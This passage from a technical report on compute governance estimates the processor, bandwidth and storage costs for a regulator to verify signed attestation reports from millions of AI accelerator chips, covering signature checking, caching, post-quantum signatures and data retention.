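Random challenges work better than scheduled reports against owners who divert chips temporarily. An owner who knows that a chip's next report is due in ten days can misuse it for nine. Under random challenges, the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of challenging each misused chip on any given day. If an owner diverts 10 chips for one day, the chance that the regulator challenges at least one of them is 65 per cent, and for 100 chips it is more than 99.99 per cent. Shavit's snapshots are also random, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each one.

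Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners can move incriminating equipment before the bill's "periodic" audits unless inspections are random or at very short notice. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background. The bill does not require random dates, though it does not prevent the Commerce Department from choosing them.

A random challenge also needs a short deadline. An owner with a day to answer could reload the approved firmware before replying, so a firmware check would need an answer within minutes. A location check could allow an hour or two, which is enough time for ordinary network faults to clear but too little to bring a chip back from another country.

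The regulator would also need a way to reach the chips, since many data centre networks do not accept connections from outside. Each chip could periodically check with the regulator for a waiting challenge, which would add many small messages but no signatures. Alternatively, the firmware could set the times itself, as in Shavit's scheme. Random timing also reduces peaks by spreading reports more evenly over the day.

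A mixed scheme would combine the strengths of scheduled reports and random challenges. If each chip reported once a month on a fixed date and also faced a 10 per cent chance of a challenge each day, 30 million chips would send about 46 reports a second. The monthly report would expose the 4 per cent of missing chips that random challenges had not yet reached.

### Arrival rates for the nine working cases

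The table gives the average number of reports per second for each combination of fleet size and interval, with random challenges added for comparison.

| Chips | Random, 10% a day | Daily | Hourly | Every minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 58 | 1,400 | 83,000 |
| 30 million | 35 | 350 | 8,300 | 500,000 |
| 100 million | 120 | 1,200 | 28,000 | 1.7 million |

The cases with daily reporting have the best support. Daily reports are more frequent than inventory and location checks require, and frequent enough for firmware checks if the chip also records its restarts. The case of 5 million chips reporting daily is closest to the Chip Security Act, which covers only exported chips, though the Act might produce far fewer reports or none. Even 100 million chips reporting daily would send a seventh as many reports as the base case.

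Hourly reporting is useful in a narrower case, when the regulator fears that owners will switch firmware between reports and has no trustworthy counter of restarts. The base case of 30 million chips reporting hourly is therefore deliberately heavy. It produces 240 times as many messages as Shavit's scheme would from the same fleet.

None of the five purposes justifies a report every minute. Officials could not act on the information that fast, taking weight snapshots every minute would halt training, and a one-minute licence would stop chips at the first network fault. The every-minute cases are useful only for stress-testing the verifier.

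## The computing needed to check signatures

The 1,000-chip example calculated the number of processor cores with the formula C = R × k / v, assuming round values of ten signature checks per report (k) and 1,000 checks per core per second (v). Nvidia's documentation allows a closer count of k, and published benchmarks give a range for v.

### Counting the checks in one report

According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a verifier follows three certificate chains for each GPU. One leads from the chip's attestation key to Nvidia's root key. The other two belong to the manifests, the signed files of reference values for the driver and the VBIOS. The verifier also needs a signed answer from the revocation service for every certificate in the three chains, with a nonce to show it is fresh.

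As in the example of 1,000 chips, the attestation report needs one signature check and the chip's certificate chain needs four. The revocation answers need another four, and the revocation service's own certificate needs one, for a total of ten. This working figure assumes that the verifier has already checked the manifests.

Checking both manifests from scratch adds 18 signature checks, assuming their certificate chains also have four signatures below the root. Each manifest then needs one check for the file, four for its certificates and four for the revocation responses.

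| Item | Signature checks | Chips that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation report | 1 | None (new every time) |
| Attestation certificate | 1 | One chip, until its firmware changes |
| Device identity certificate | 1 | One chip, permanently |
| Provisioner and model certificates | 2 | Many thousands |
| Revocation answers for the two chip-specific certificates | 2 | One chip |
| Revocation answers for the two shared certificates | 2 | Many thousands |
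| Revocation service's certificate | 1 | All |
| Driver manifest, with certificates and revocation answers | 9 | All with the same driver version |
| VBIOS manifest, with certificates and revocation answers | 9 | All with the same VBIOS version |
| Total | 28 | |

These numbers are for Nvidia's chips, which made up about half the fleet in October 2025, but the estimates below apply them to every maker's chips. A regulator that also wanted evidence about the host's software would have to check an Intel processor's quote for each server. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security firm's study of H100s on Google's cloud, describes a quote that arrives with a signed attestation key and a chain of three certificates. That adds four checks per server, or half a check per GPU in a server of eight.

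### What the verifier can cache

Only five of the 28 checks concern a single chip. The other 23 are the same for thousands or millions of chips, so the verifier can cache their results. If the fleet used 1,000 different manifests, rechecking each one every hour would take 2.5 checks a second, compared with 150,000 a second if the verifier rechecked two manifests for every report in the base case.

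The shared certificates are just as easy to store. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU supplies only the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver gives the verifier the other three. A regulator could keep its own copies of those three instead of asking the chip's owner for them.

Stored results need an expiry date. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for Trust Authority, its attestation service, the chip's own certificate chain is valid until the end of the year 9999, so it effectively never expires. The chain for the driver manifest expires in December 2027 and the one for the VBIOS manifest in October 2027, so the verifier would have to replace them periodically.

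The verifier can also check the two chip-specific certificates in full once, store a 32-byte hash of each, and afterwards only compare hashes. For 30 million chips, the hashes take about 1.9 gigabytes of memory. A chip's attestation key depends on its firmware, so a firmware update produces a new certificate. Even if every chip updated once a month, the verifier would receive only about 12 new certificates a second.

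Revocation is the remaining difficulty, because Nvidia's procedure calls for a fresh answer each time. A regulator could instead reuse each answer for a day. Each hourly report would then need one signature check of its own plus a twenty-fourth of two revocation checks, or 1.08 checks in all. The regulator might accept reports from a leaked key for up to a day after Nvidia revoked it, but that risk is small compared with the weeks or months that the key may have been in use before anybody noticed. Intel publishes revocation lists for its processors, and a single signature on such a list covers every certificate it names. If Nvidia published one for its GPUs, the regulator would no longer need chip-specific queries.

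### How fast one core checks a signature

Nvidia's GPUs sign their reports with ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve algorithm that uses 384-bit numbers. Nvidia (2025) lists the same algorithm for its network devices, so a rule that covered network cards would add checks that each take the same amount of computing.

eBATS, an academic benchmarking project, provides the most systematic measurements. Its *Measurements of public-key signature systems on one machine* (2026) gives the median number of processor cycles needed to verify a signature on a 59-byte message, using a performance core of an Intel Core i3-1215U, a 2022 laptop chip. The last column converts cycles into checks per second, assuming a core speed of 3 gigahertz, which is typical of servers.

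| Algorithm | Cycles per check | Checks per second at 3 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 2,014,300 | 1,490 |
| ECDSA P-256 | 272,321 | 11,000 |
| Ed25519 | 131,936 | 22,700 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 71,862 | 41,700 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 118,677 | 25,300 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 190,848 | 15,700 |

ML-DSA is a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, and the last three rows are its three security levels. eBATS tested Dilithium, the design the standard is based on, so the speeds should be close but not identical. Real reports are longer than 59 bytes, and hashing 10,000 bytes takes roughly 50,000 cycles. That adds 2 or 3 per cent to a P-384 check and a larger share to checks with the faster algorithms.

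P-384 is by far the slowest of these, and its speed depends heavily on the software. *Test results for amd64, cezanne, crypto_sign/ecdonaldp384* (2026) shows that eBATS ran OpenSSL's P-384 code on at least one AMD processor, and it probably did so on the Intel one too. OpenSSL is the most widely used cryptography library, but its developers have put much more effort into tuning P-256 than P-384. Benchmarks for Joe Birr-Pixton's Graviola library (2024) also cover other libraries running P-384. In *p384-ecdsa-verify/aws-lc-rs*, Amazon's AWS-LC library took 147 microseconds per check on an x86-64 processor, or 6,800 checks a second, and 154 microseconds on an Arm processor. The ring library took 540 microseconds in *p384-ecdsa-verify/ring*, and the RustCrypto library took 1.09 milliseconds, or 914 checks a second, in *p384-ecdsa-verify/rustcrypto*.

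The fastest library is therefore about seven times as fast as the slowest for the same algorithm. A DZone article on Ampere's server processors likewise reports that AWS-LC outperformed OpenSSL 3.3.0 at ECDSA verification on a single core of an Altra Max. The assumed rate of 1,000 checks per second is near the bottom of the range, and a regulator that chose a fast library could expect several times as many.

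A later move to post-quantum signatures would not increase this part of the load. But during a transition, a cautious verifier might require both a P-384 and an ML-DSA-65 signature. Checking the ML-DSA-65 signature as well would add only about 6 per cent to the time, by eBATS's figures. The drawback of ML-DSA is that its signatures are large, which increases traffic and storage.

### From checks to servers and cost

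In the base case, the verifier receives 8,333 reports a second. Each report needs ten checks, so the verifier must do about 83,000 checks a second, which takes 84 cores at 1,000 checks a second per core. If the same chips reported every minute, the verifier would need 60 times as many cores, or 5,000.

The next table repeats the calculation with different amounts of caching, and with AWS-LC's measured speed of 6,800 checks a second. The first two columns of core counts assume hourly reports.

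| What the verifier caches | Checks per report | Cores at 1,000 checks/s | Cores with AWS-LC | Every minute, at 1,000 checks/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 234 | 35 | 14,000 |
| Manifests | 10 | 84 | 13 | 5,000 |
| Manifests and shared certificates | 5 | 42 | 7 | 2,500 |
| All certificates, with daily revocation checks | 1.08 if hourly, 1.001 if every minute | 10 | 2 | 501 |

Caching everything cuts the work by a factor of 26, and the faster library cuts it by a factor of nearly seven. Together they reduce the number of cores needed in the base case from 234 to two.

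These cost estimates assume servers with 64 cores and a price of 10 US cents per core per hour, about what a large cloud provider might charge. One core then costs $876 a year. The 84 cores of the base case would fit in two servers and cost about $74,000 a year, less than the salary of one engineer. The 5,000 cores for reports every minute would fill 79 servers and cost $4.4 million a year. The most extreme working case, 100 million chips reporting every minute with ten checks per report, needs about 16,700 cores, which would fill 261 servers and cost $14.6 million a year. These figures are for average load and include no spare capacity for peaks.

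### Work other than signatures

For each report the verifier also issues a nonce, receives and parses the message, looks up the chip's record, compares the measurements and records the result. *GPU Claims* lists several small tests besides the signature checks. The firmware identifier in the attestation certificate must match the one in the report, the driver and VBIOS versions must match those in the manifests, and the two manifests must not both claim the same measurement slot. These tests and the main comparison of 64 measurement records with their approved values all compare short strings, and together they should take microseconds.

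Parsing and data handling take longer than the signature arithmetic. synta, a certificate-handling library, has a benchmark that verifies 1,024 certificates signed with ML-DSA-65 in 23.15 milliseconds. synta's developers ran an earlier version of the test on a laptop with an Intel i7-12800H, using 16 threads. If the newer figure comes from the same set-up, each thread verified about 2,800 certificates a second, roughly a ninth of the rate calculated from eBATS's cycle counts for the bare algorithm. Part of the gap must come from the laptop's weaker cores and from threads sharing a core. But the same developers cut the time for 1,024 revocation answers from 36.57 to 19.14 milliseconds by removing a layer of software between their code and OpenSSL, so the arithmetic can't have taken most of the original time.

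If everything besides signatures, including the encrypted connection and the database, takes one millisecond of processor time per report, it needs 8.3 cores in the base case. Ten P-384 checks per report, at 1,000 checks a second per core, take ten milliseconds, ten times as long as the other work. With full caching and AWS-LC, signatures take 0.16 milliseconds, about a sixth as long as the other work. The base case would then need about ten cores in total, and further savings on signatures would make little difference.

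When reports arrive every minute, the database is a greater concern than the processors. Each report requires at least one read and one write of the chip's record. One well-equipped database server could probably handle 8,333 reports a second, but at 500,000 a second the regulator would have to divide the records among many servers. Dividing them is simpler than in most large systems, because no report requires another chip's record and the regulator can assign chips to servers by identification number.

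Signing the results could add as much work as checking the reports. Producing a P-384 signature takes 2.26 million cycles by eBATS's figures, slightly more than checking one. Signing each result separately would occupy 6.3 cores in the base case. The signing key would usually be kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and never releases the key. If one module made 2,000 signatures a second, the regulator would need five for hourly reports and 250 for reports every minute.

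Nvidia's remote attestation service has to sign its results because customers pass them on to other parties. A regulator that checks reports for its own use could record the outcome without signing it. If it wanted tamper-evident records, it could arrange each second's results in a hash tree, which hashes each result and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. The regulator would sign only that last hash, once a second. Anyone can later confirm that one of the 8,333 results belongs to the tree by using about 14 intermediate hashes, or 448 bytes. One module would then be enough for any of the working cases.

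### Why one report can take much longer than the arithmetic

Ten P-384 signature checks take 1.5 to 11 milliseconds, depending on the library. Measured attestation times are usually far longer, but most of that time is spent on other steps.

In two systems with published timings, the device that signs an attestation spends far more time on it than the server that checks it. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes a system that detects cheating in computer games through the TPM, a security component in ordinary PCs. Over 50 runs, the PC took an average of 2.10 seconds to produce its signed statement, and the network round trip and the server's verification together took 0.70 seconds. A first attestation took 15 seconds in total, mainly because the PC had to read a log of about 8,000 loaded files. With that log cached, the total fell to just under three seconds. In *SRAS* (2024), a scheme for organisations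 that compute jointly inside protected memory areas, producing and posting a piece of evidence took 193.7 milliseconds, while downloading it, checking it and issuing a certificate took 2.8 milliseconds. Neither system uses GPUs, so the absolute times are of little use for estimating how long an H100 would take.

Fetching supporting data also causes delay. If a verifier queries the revocation service about four certificates in sequence and each response takes 50 milliseconds, it waits 200 milliseconds to do a few milliseconds of arithmetic. *EnclaveX* (2026) timed attestation on a machine with an Nvidia H200 and an Intel processor, and ran Intel's certificate-caching service on the same host to keep such delays out of its measurements. A regulator's verifier would need a similar local cache.

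Delays are a bigger problem when one verification service relies on another. Intel's Trust Authority can check a CPU and its GPUs together, but by default it forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service and waits for the reply. Intel warns that the nonce may expire before the request completes if the delay is long, and advises customers to build in retries. Customers who do not supply an Nvidia access key get no guaranteed level of service, and Nvidia may limit their requests. Intel also offers a local verifier, but it still fetches manifests and revocation status from Nvidia.

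Slow replies do not increase the number of processors the regulator needs, since a core can work on other reports while one waits. The number of reports in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each takes. In the base case, each report takes 0.7 seconds, so about 5,800 are open at once, and at 10,000 bytes each they occupy 58 megabytes of memory. Reports sent every minute would raise these figures to only 350,000 reports and 3.5 gigabytes. The delay does affect the deadline for an answer, which must allow for a slow chip, a slow network and at least one retry.

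### Batch verification and aggregate signatures

Some signature schemes let a verifier check many signatures together for less than the cost of checking them one by one. In Ed25519, a signature consists of a point R and a number s. The verifier accepts it if

s·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point, A is the signer's public key and h is a hash that covers the message. To check a batch, the verifier multiplies each equation by its own random number z and adds them all up:

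(Σ zᵢsᵢ)·B = Σ zᵢ·Rᵢ + Σ (zᵢhᵢ)·Aᵢ

The random numbers stop an attacker from submitting two false signatures whose errors cancel. The combined sum takes less computation than separate checks because the whole batch shares the doubling steps, which take up much of the time in a single check. For batches of about 64, this cuts the computation roughly in half.

Batch verification doesn't apply directly to Nvidia's reports. An ECDSA signature contains only the horizontal coordinate of the point R, and two points on the curve share each horizontal coordinate. The verifier would have to guess which of the two the signer used, and for 64 signatures there are 2⁶⁴ combinations. One extra bit per signature removes the ambiguity. The chip's host could work out that bit without any secret key, and a wrong bit would only make the batch fail.

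A failed batch shows only that at least one signature is bad. The verifier can find a single bad signature among 64 in six rounds by repeatedly splitting the batch in half and testing each part. An owner who wanted to slow the regulator down could put one bad signature in every batch. Batching is hardly worth this complication when it only halves a load of a few dozen cores, though it might be if accelerators reported every minute.

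Aggregate signatures merge many signatures into one short one. In the best-known scheme, BLS, checking an aggregate over n different messages takes n + 1 operations called pairings, and a single pairing takes longer than a P-256 check. The regulator would receive far fewer bytes but save little or no computing, because every chip's report is different. Existing accelerators do not produce BLS signatures, so using the scheme would require new hardware.

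### Letting someone else check first

The regulator's computing load falls most if another party checks the reports and sends it only the outcome. In the base case this saves at most a few servers, so a regulator would do it mainly for other reasons, such as reducing traffic or letting data centre operators keep details of their machines private. The regulator must then also trust the party that does the checking.

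The chip maker is the easiest candidate to check reports for the regulator. Intel's service already accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns one signed result with an overall verdict and details for each device. If every eight-GPU server sent such a result, the regulator would receive about 1,040 a second and could check one signature on each with a single core. CENSUS notes that this kind of service simplifies the client's work but adds a party to trust, and recommends that clients verify the measurements themselves. A regulator that checks every report itself already relies on Nvidia's reference values and on Nvidia not to certify keys for chips that do not exist. Accepting Nvidia's verdicts would only add reliance on its verification software and the staff who run it.

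A verifier inside each rack could check the reports from its 72 chips and send the regulator one summary, so the whole fleet would send 116 summaries a second. To be able to trust these summaries, the regulator would supply the verification program and run it in a protected virtual machine, whose processor would sign a statement of what was running. The regulator would have to trust the processor maker's protections against an operator who has physical access to the machine. An operator who extracted that processor's key could fake the summary for all 72 chips, whereas faking their reports under direct reporting would require extracting 72 keys.

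The weakest arrangement is for the operator to check its own chips with its own software, since the operator is the party the regulator wants to check. Random re-checks can make up for some of this weakness. The operator would keep the full reports and send the regulator a summary with a hash of each one, and the regulator would then request a random 1 per cent of the reports. The operator has to send the hashes first, because otherwise it could wait to see which reports the regulator wanted, reload the approved firmware on those chips and have them sign the old nonces.

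Re-checking 1 per cent of the reports means checking 83 reports a second, which needs less than one core at ten signature checks per report. If an operator falsified one chip's hourly reports for a week, the chance that the regulator would ask for at least one of the 168 false reports is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸, or about 82 per cent. With ten chips, the regulator would be practically certain to ask for one. An operator who hid a single chip for an hour would nearly always succeed, but that little computing is of little use for training a frontier model.

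## Network traffic and storage

Checking the signatures in the base case takes about two servers. The regulator also has to receive the reports and decide how much of them to keep, and both tasks depend on the report size, s. The examples so far use 10,000 bytes for s. Nvidia documents the format of its reports and the memory its software reserves for them, which is enough to test that assumption.

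### The parts of one report

According to Nvidia, its GPUs' attestation reports are SPDM 1.1 messages. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard for how a device identifies itself and describes its firmware, and it fixes the length of most fields. Each of the H100's 64 measurement records contains seven bytes of labels plus a value, usually a hash. A hash takes 48 bytes with SHA-384, which Nvidia lists for its network devices, or 64 bytes with SHA-512. The signature is 96 bytes long and covers two 32-byte nonces, one from the verifier and one from the chip. The block that identifies the driver and firmware varies in length, but SPDM limits it to 1,024 bytes.

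The certificates take up nearly as much space as the report. Nvidia's programming documentation for *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuCertificate* lists 5,120 bytes reserved for the attestation certificate chain and 4,096 for the device's own chain. This is exactly 1,024 bytes per certificate if the attestation chain holds the five certificates that Gu and colleagues found and the device chain leaves out the attestation certificate. Certificates with P-384 keys are usually smaller, and the low estimate below assumes 700 bytes each. Message overhead covers web headers, encryption and the addressing of network packets.

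| Part | Low estimate (bytes) | High estimate (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 measurement records | 3,520 | 4,544 |
| Nonces and fixed headers | 79 | 79 |
| Driver and firmware block | 500 | 1,024 |
| Signature | 96 | 96 |
| Five certificates | 3,500 | 5,120 |
| Message overhead | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,195 | 11,863 |

The midpoint is almost exactly 10,000 bytes. The report without its certificates and overhead is 4,200 to 5,700 bytes, which fits in the 8,192 bytes that Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport* reserves for it.

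Other devices send less than the GPU. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's confidential computing, gives a size of about 1 kilobyte for an AMD processor's report. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives the length of almost every value that the ConnectX-8 network adapter reports, and these lengths add up to 736 bytes. With labels, nonces and a signature, the adapter's report would take about 1.1 kilobytes. The GPU's report is larger because it has 64 records, while the adapter's has about 20.

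Two things could push a GPU's report well above 10 kilobytes. Some boards have a separate security controller that signs its own report, for which Nvidia's software reserves another 4,096 bytes. Web services also often send binary data as text, which makes it longer. Intel's client software, for example, writes the 32-byte nonce in hexadecimal, which doubles its length. Base64 encoding is more compact but still adds a third, which would bring a typical report to about 13 kilobytes. A regulator that designed its own message format could avoid the encoding overhead by accepting binary data.

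Requiring a report from every attesting component would also raise the total. If the other 2.1 components per GPU resembled the network adapter and each sent its own certificates, they would add about 12 kilobytes and more than double the data the regulator receives.

### Traffic and storage for the nine working cases

At 10,000 bytes per report, the base case produces 83 megabytes (0.67 gigabits) a second, which a single ordinary server can receive. The table shows the average incoming traffic for each working case and the storage needed for one year if the regulator keeps every report in full.

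| Chips | Daily | Hourly | Every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4.6 Mbit/s; 18 TB | 110 Mbit/s; 440 TB | 6.7 Gbit/s; 26 PB |
| 30 million | 28 Mbit/s; 110 TB | 0.67 Gbit/s; 2.6 PB | 40 Gbit/s; 158 PB |
| 100 million | 93 Mbit/s; 370 TB | 2.2 Gbit/s; 8.8 PB | 133 Gbit/s; 526 PB |

The network load is small in all the daily and hourly cases. It is also small for the chips' owners, since a data centre with 100,000 accelerators reporting hourly would send about 2 megabits a second. Storage is a bigger problem because the reports accumulate. The base case adds 7.2 terabytes a day, so a regulator that kept five years of reports would hold 13 petabytes.

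### Nonces, replies and revocation answers

Each report also involves three smaller messages. The chip requests a nonce, the verifier sends one, and the verifier confirms receipt after checking the report. If each message takes 300 bytes with its headers, the three add 900 bytes per report, or 7.5 megabytes a second in the base case. The nonces themselves account for only 0.27 megabytes a second of that.

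Opening a new encrypted connection for every report would add perhaps 5 kilobytes per report, most of it the verifier's own certificates sent to the chip. Traffic in both directions would then total about 1.06 gigabits a second. If the eight GPUs in a server shared one connection, the total would fall to 0.77 gigabits a second.

Sending every chip a signed result for its report would add 29 megabytes a second of traffic. The current version of the result in Nvidia's documentation has 31 fields for each GPU, with long names such as "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified". The fields take about 2 kilobytes written out, and text encoding and signatures would bring this to roughly 3.5 kilobytes. A regulator has little reason to send the full result, since the chip needs to know only whether to try again.

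Revocation answers come from the manufacturer but use the same incoming link as the chips' reports. If each answer takes 1,500 bytes and the verifier requests four for every report, they add 50 megabytes a second, equal to 60 per cent of the report traffic. Reusing each chip's two answers for a day cuts this to about 1 megabyte a second and also saves signature checks.

### Post-quantum signatures

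ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature algorithm that NIST specifies in FIPS 204, produces signatures that are quick to check but long. Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA* documentation lists signatures of 2,420, 3,309 and 4,627 bytes for the three security levels, and public keys of 1,312, 1,952 and 2,592 bytes. With P-384, a signature takes 96 bytes and a public key 97.

A report with five certificates contains six signatures and five public keys. In P-384 these take about 1,060 bytes. With ML-DSA-65, the middle level, they take

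6 × 3,309 + 5 × 1,952 = 29,614 bytes

so the whole report grows from 10,000 to about 38,600 bytes. The table compares this with a scheme in which the chip sends its certificates once and afterwards sends only the report. It assumes that the five certificates account for 4,000 of the 10,000 bytes today.

| Signature algorithm | Bytes with certificates | Bytes without certificates | Storage for a year, with certificates | Storage for a year, without |
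|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2.6 PB | 1.6 PB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 30,000 | 8,300 | 7.9 PB | 2.2 PB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 38,600 | 9,200 | 10.1 PB | 2.4 PB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 49,700 | 10,500 | 13.1 PB | 2.8 PB |

Sending the certificates only once reduces the data sent by 40 per cent with P-384, the current algorithm, and by 76 per cent with ML-DSA-65. An ML-DSA-65 report without certificates is smaller than a P-384 report with them, so a regulator that adopted this rule early could switch algorithms without needing more bandwidth.

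A chip would have to send a new certificate after a firmware update but not after a restart, because the H100, according to Nertney, generates its attestation key deterministically at each full reset. If every chip updated its firmware monthly, the new certificates would add about 10 kilobytes a second of traffic with today's signature scheme and about 70 with ML-DSA-65.

Existing software would need changes too. One ML-DSA-65 certificate contains at least 5,261 bytes of key and signature, more than Nvidia's library reserves for the entire five-certificate chain.

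### What to keep, and what it proves later

A regulator that deleted each report right after checking it would have no evidence to show a court, an auditor or another government. Rules for what to keep range from storing every byte to storing a short note for each chip.

The costs below assume round prices close to the list prices of large cloud companies in recent years. Storage that the regulator can read immediately costs 2 US cents per gigabyte per month, and archive storage that takes hours to read costs 0.1 cents. Each row gives the amount of data the base case produces in one year and the cost of keeping it in immediately readable storage for one year.

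| Rule | Stored per year | Cost per year | What an auditor can establish later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report whole | 2.6 PB | $630,000 | Repeat every check |
| Every report without repeated content | 53 TB | $12,600 | Repeat every check |
| Hash log and daily summaries | 18 TB | $4,300 | Confirm a report that somebody else kept |
| Changes of state only | 3.6 TB | $860 | Confirm each new configuration |

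Unless a chip's firmware or settings change, its successive reports differ only in their nonces and signatures. The regulator could save most of the storage space by storing the unchanging part once and keeping about 200 bytes for each report: 64 for the nonces, 96 for the signature, and the rest for the time, the chip's number and a pointer to the stored part. An auditor could still rebuild the exact message that the chip signed and check the signature again. This works only if no measurement varies from one report to the next, which a regulator would have to test on each model of chip.

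With this method, storing a report every minute would take only 3.2 petabytes a year, about as much as storing whole reports every hour. ML-DSA-65 would undo much of the saving because its signatures cannot be compressed. Each report would then take up about 3,400 bytes, and hourly reports would total 0.9 petabytes a year.

Repeating an old check also requires storing the evidence that was valid at the time. The approved measurements take little space because one file serves many devices. Nvidia's reference files for its switch trays, for example, leave out serial numbers and other device-specific values. The two chip-specific certificates for each of 30 million chips take about 48 gigabytes in total. Revocation responses take much more space, because two 1,500-byte responses per chip per day add up to 33 terabytes a year. If Nvidia published a signed revocation list once a day, storing one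 copy of each list would be enough.

A hash log keeps a 64-byte entry for each report, containing the report's hash, the time and the outcome. The chip's owner keeps the report itself. If a dispute arises, the owner produces the report, and the auditor computes its hash, finds the matching entry and repeats the signature check. Public logs of web certificates use a similar technique. The regulator could store even less, about 5 gigabytes a year, by keeping only the signed hash that covers each second's results. Owners would then have to keep the hashes that link their reports to that signed hash.

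Owners who store their own reports could delete an incriminating one, leaving the regulator with only its own note that the report failed. A rule treating missing reports as failed would remove the benefit of deleting them. The daily summaries, assumed to take 100 bytes per chip, would record the number of valid and failed reports, the times of the first and last reports, and the firmware versions. They would let officials find every chip that ran a faulty firmware version without asking the owners.

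If only changes of state are kept, a full report is stored when a chip first registers and whenever its configuration changes, which is assumed here to happen once a month. These reports are strong evidence of each configuration but give no evidence of what happened between changes. If the regulator accuses an owner of switching off a chip for a week, neither side can use the stored reports to settle the dispute.

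A hash log would also have an advantage over stored signatures if a future quantum computer could forge P-384 signatures. A valid signature on a report dated years earlier would then prove little on its own, because somebody might have forged the report recently. A hash that the regulator had published at the time would show that the report already existed.

The rules can also be combined. Keeping whole reports for 90 days, and only the hash log and summaries after that, would require about 650 terabytes of readily accessible storage, at $156,000 a year. This would cover the period when officials are most likely to start an investigation. Removing repeated content would reduce the cost to about $3,000 a year.

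### When bytes cost more than signatures

In the base case, storing whole reports costs more than checking them. Ten signature checks per report need 84 cores, which cost $74,000 a year, while storing a year of whole reports for one year costs $630,000. Archive storage would reduce the storage cost to about $32,000 a year, less than the cost of the checks. With AWS-LC, the fast signature library, the checks would need only 13 cores and cost $11,400 a year, so archive storage would again cost more than checking.

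The size at which the two costs are equal, s*, follows from the symbols already in use:

s* = (k / v) × c / (q × D)

Here c is the price of one core for a second and q is the price of storing one byte for a second. With ten checks per report, 1,000 checks per second and a year's retention, s* is about 1,200 bytes for immediately readable storage and 23,000 bytes for an archive. A whole report of 10,000 bytes lies between the two. Keeping it in immediately readable storage for six weeks costs as much as checking it once.

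These amounts are all small for a government agency, and the regulator can choose how much to store. They could become large if they included evidence about workloads, because some of that evidence takes far more space than an attestation report.

### Workload evidence in bytes

Sixteen eight-byte usage counters would add only 128 bytes to each report, and the report's signature would cover them, so the regulator would have no extra signature to check.

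Hashes of training snapshots are also small. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot of each chip's weights every ten days, and an assumed 500 bytes per signed hash, 30 million chips would send 1.5 gigabytes a day. The weights are much harder to send. Each H100 in the machine that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3 million snapshots a day could contain up to 240 petabytes. Sending that much to the regulator would require about 22 terabits a second.

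Shavit avoids this by leaving the weights with the owner, who then pays to store them. Keeping a year of snapshots from one chip would take up to 2.9 terabytes, at about $700 a year on immediately readable storage or $35 in an archive. The actual amounts should be lower, since weights rarely fill a chip's memory and many chips in a training run hold identical copies. An inspector who examined one snapshot from each of 6,000 chips a year, as in Shavit's example, would read at most 480 terabytes a year.

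Telemetry, the stream of sensor readings and activity counts that operators use to manage their machines, takes the most space. pkg.go.dev's *nvml* (2026), the documentation for a programming interface to Nvidia's management library, lists at least 151 numbered fields for a GPU, including memory errors, energy consumption and the traffic on each link to other GPUs. The table assumes 151 fields of eight bytes each, or about 1,200 bytes per sample.

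| Evidence from 30 million chips | Bytes per chip per hour | Average traffic | Storage for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation report, hourly | 10,000 | 0.67 Gbit/s | 2.6 PB |
| 16 usage counters, hourly | 128 | 8.5 Mbit/s | 34 TB |
| Snapshot hash, every ten days | 2 | 0.14 Mbit/s | 0.5 TB |
| All telemetry fields, hourly | 1,200 | 81 Mbit/s | 320 TB |
| All telemetry fields, every minute | 72,000 | 4.8 Gbit/s | 19 PB |
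| All telemetry fields, every second | 4.3 million | 290 Gbit/s | 1,140 PB |

Telemetry sampled every second would produce over 400 times as much data as the reports. Storing one year's telemetry for a year would cost about $270 million, or $14 million in archival storage. Compression might reduce this tenfold, since error counts rarely change, and a regulator would not want every field. Even so, storage would cost hundreds of times more than checking signatures.

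If readings were taken every second, telemetry would also start to add noticeably to the verifier's processor load. The chip could sign one hash for a whole hour of telemetry, so the number of signatures would stay the same, but the verifier would have to recompute that hash. Hashing takes roughly five processor cycles per byte, so an hour of readings would need about 22 million cycles, compared with 20 million for ten P-384 checks by eBATS's figures.

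Sending summaries instead of raw readings would avoid most of the traffic. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) does this for timing measurements from rented GPUs. Its verifier receives a summary with counts, averages, variances and extremes, together with hashes of the summary and of the archived raw data. The verifier recomputes the claim from the summary without access to the GPU or the full data. Unlike the raw data, the summary does not grow with the length of the experiment. A data centre that sent an hourly average, variance, minimum and maximum for each of the 151 fields would send 4,800 bytes per chip each hour, about half as much as the report and 1/900 as much as the readings themselves.

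A hash in such a summary commits the data centre to its raw data, so the data centre could not alter the data after an inspector asked for it. The hash does not show that the data was accurate to begin with. The management library reads its values through the driver, which the owner controls, and Nvidia's chips do not sign them. Until chips sign their own usage data, a regulator that collected telemetry every second would pay to store unverified data from the owner.

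## Load peaks, failed reports and the staff to handle them

The estimates of cores, traffic and storage assume that reports arrive evenly through the day and that all of them pass. In practice, chips that lose contact with the regulator at the same time will all try to report again at once, and some chips run by honest operators will fail a check or stop reporting. Extra servers can handle the peaks cheaply, but failures cost far more because people have to investigate them.

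### When all the chips report at once

Chance alone produces almost no peaks. If 30 million chips reported at unrelated times, an average of 8,333 reports would arrive each second, with a standard deviation of about 91. A second with at least 5 per cent more reports than average would occur less than once a day.

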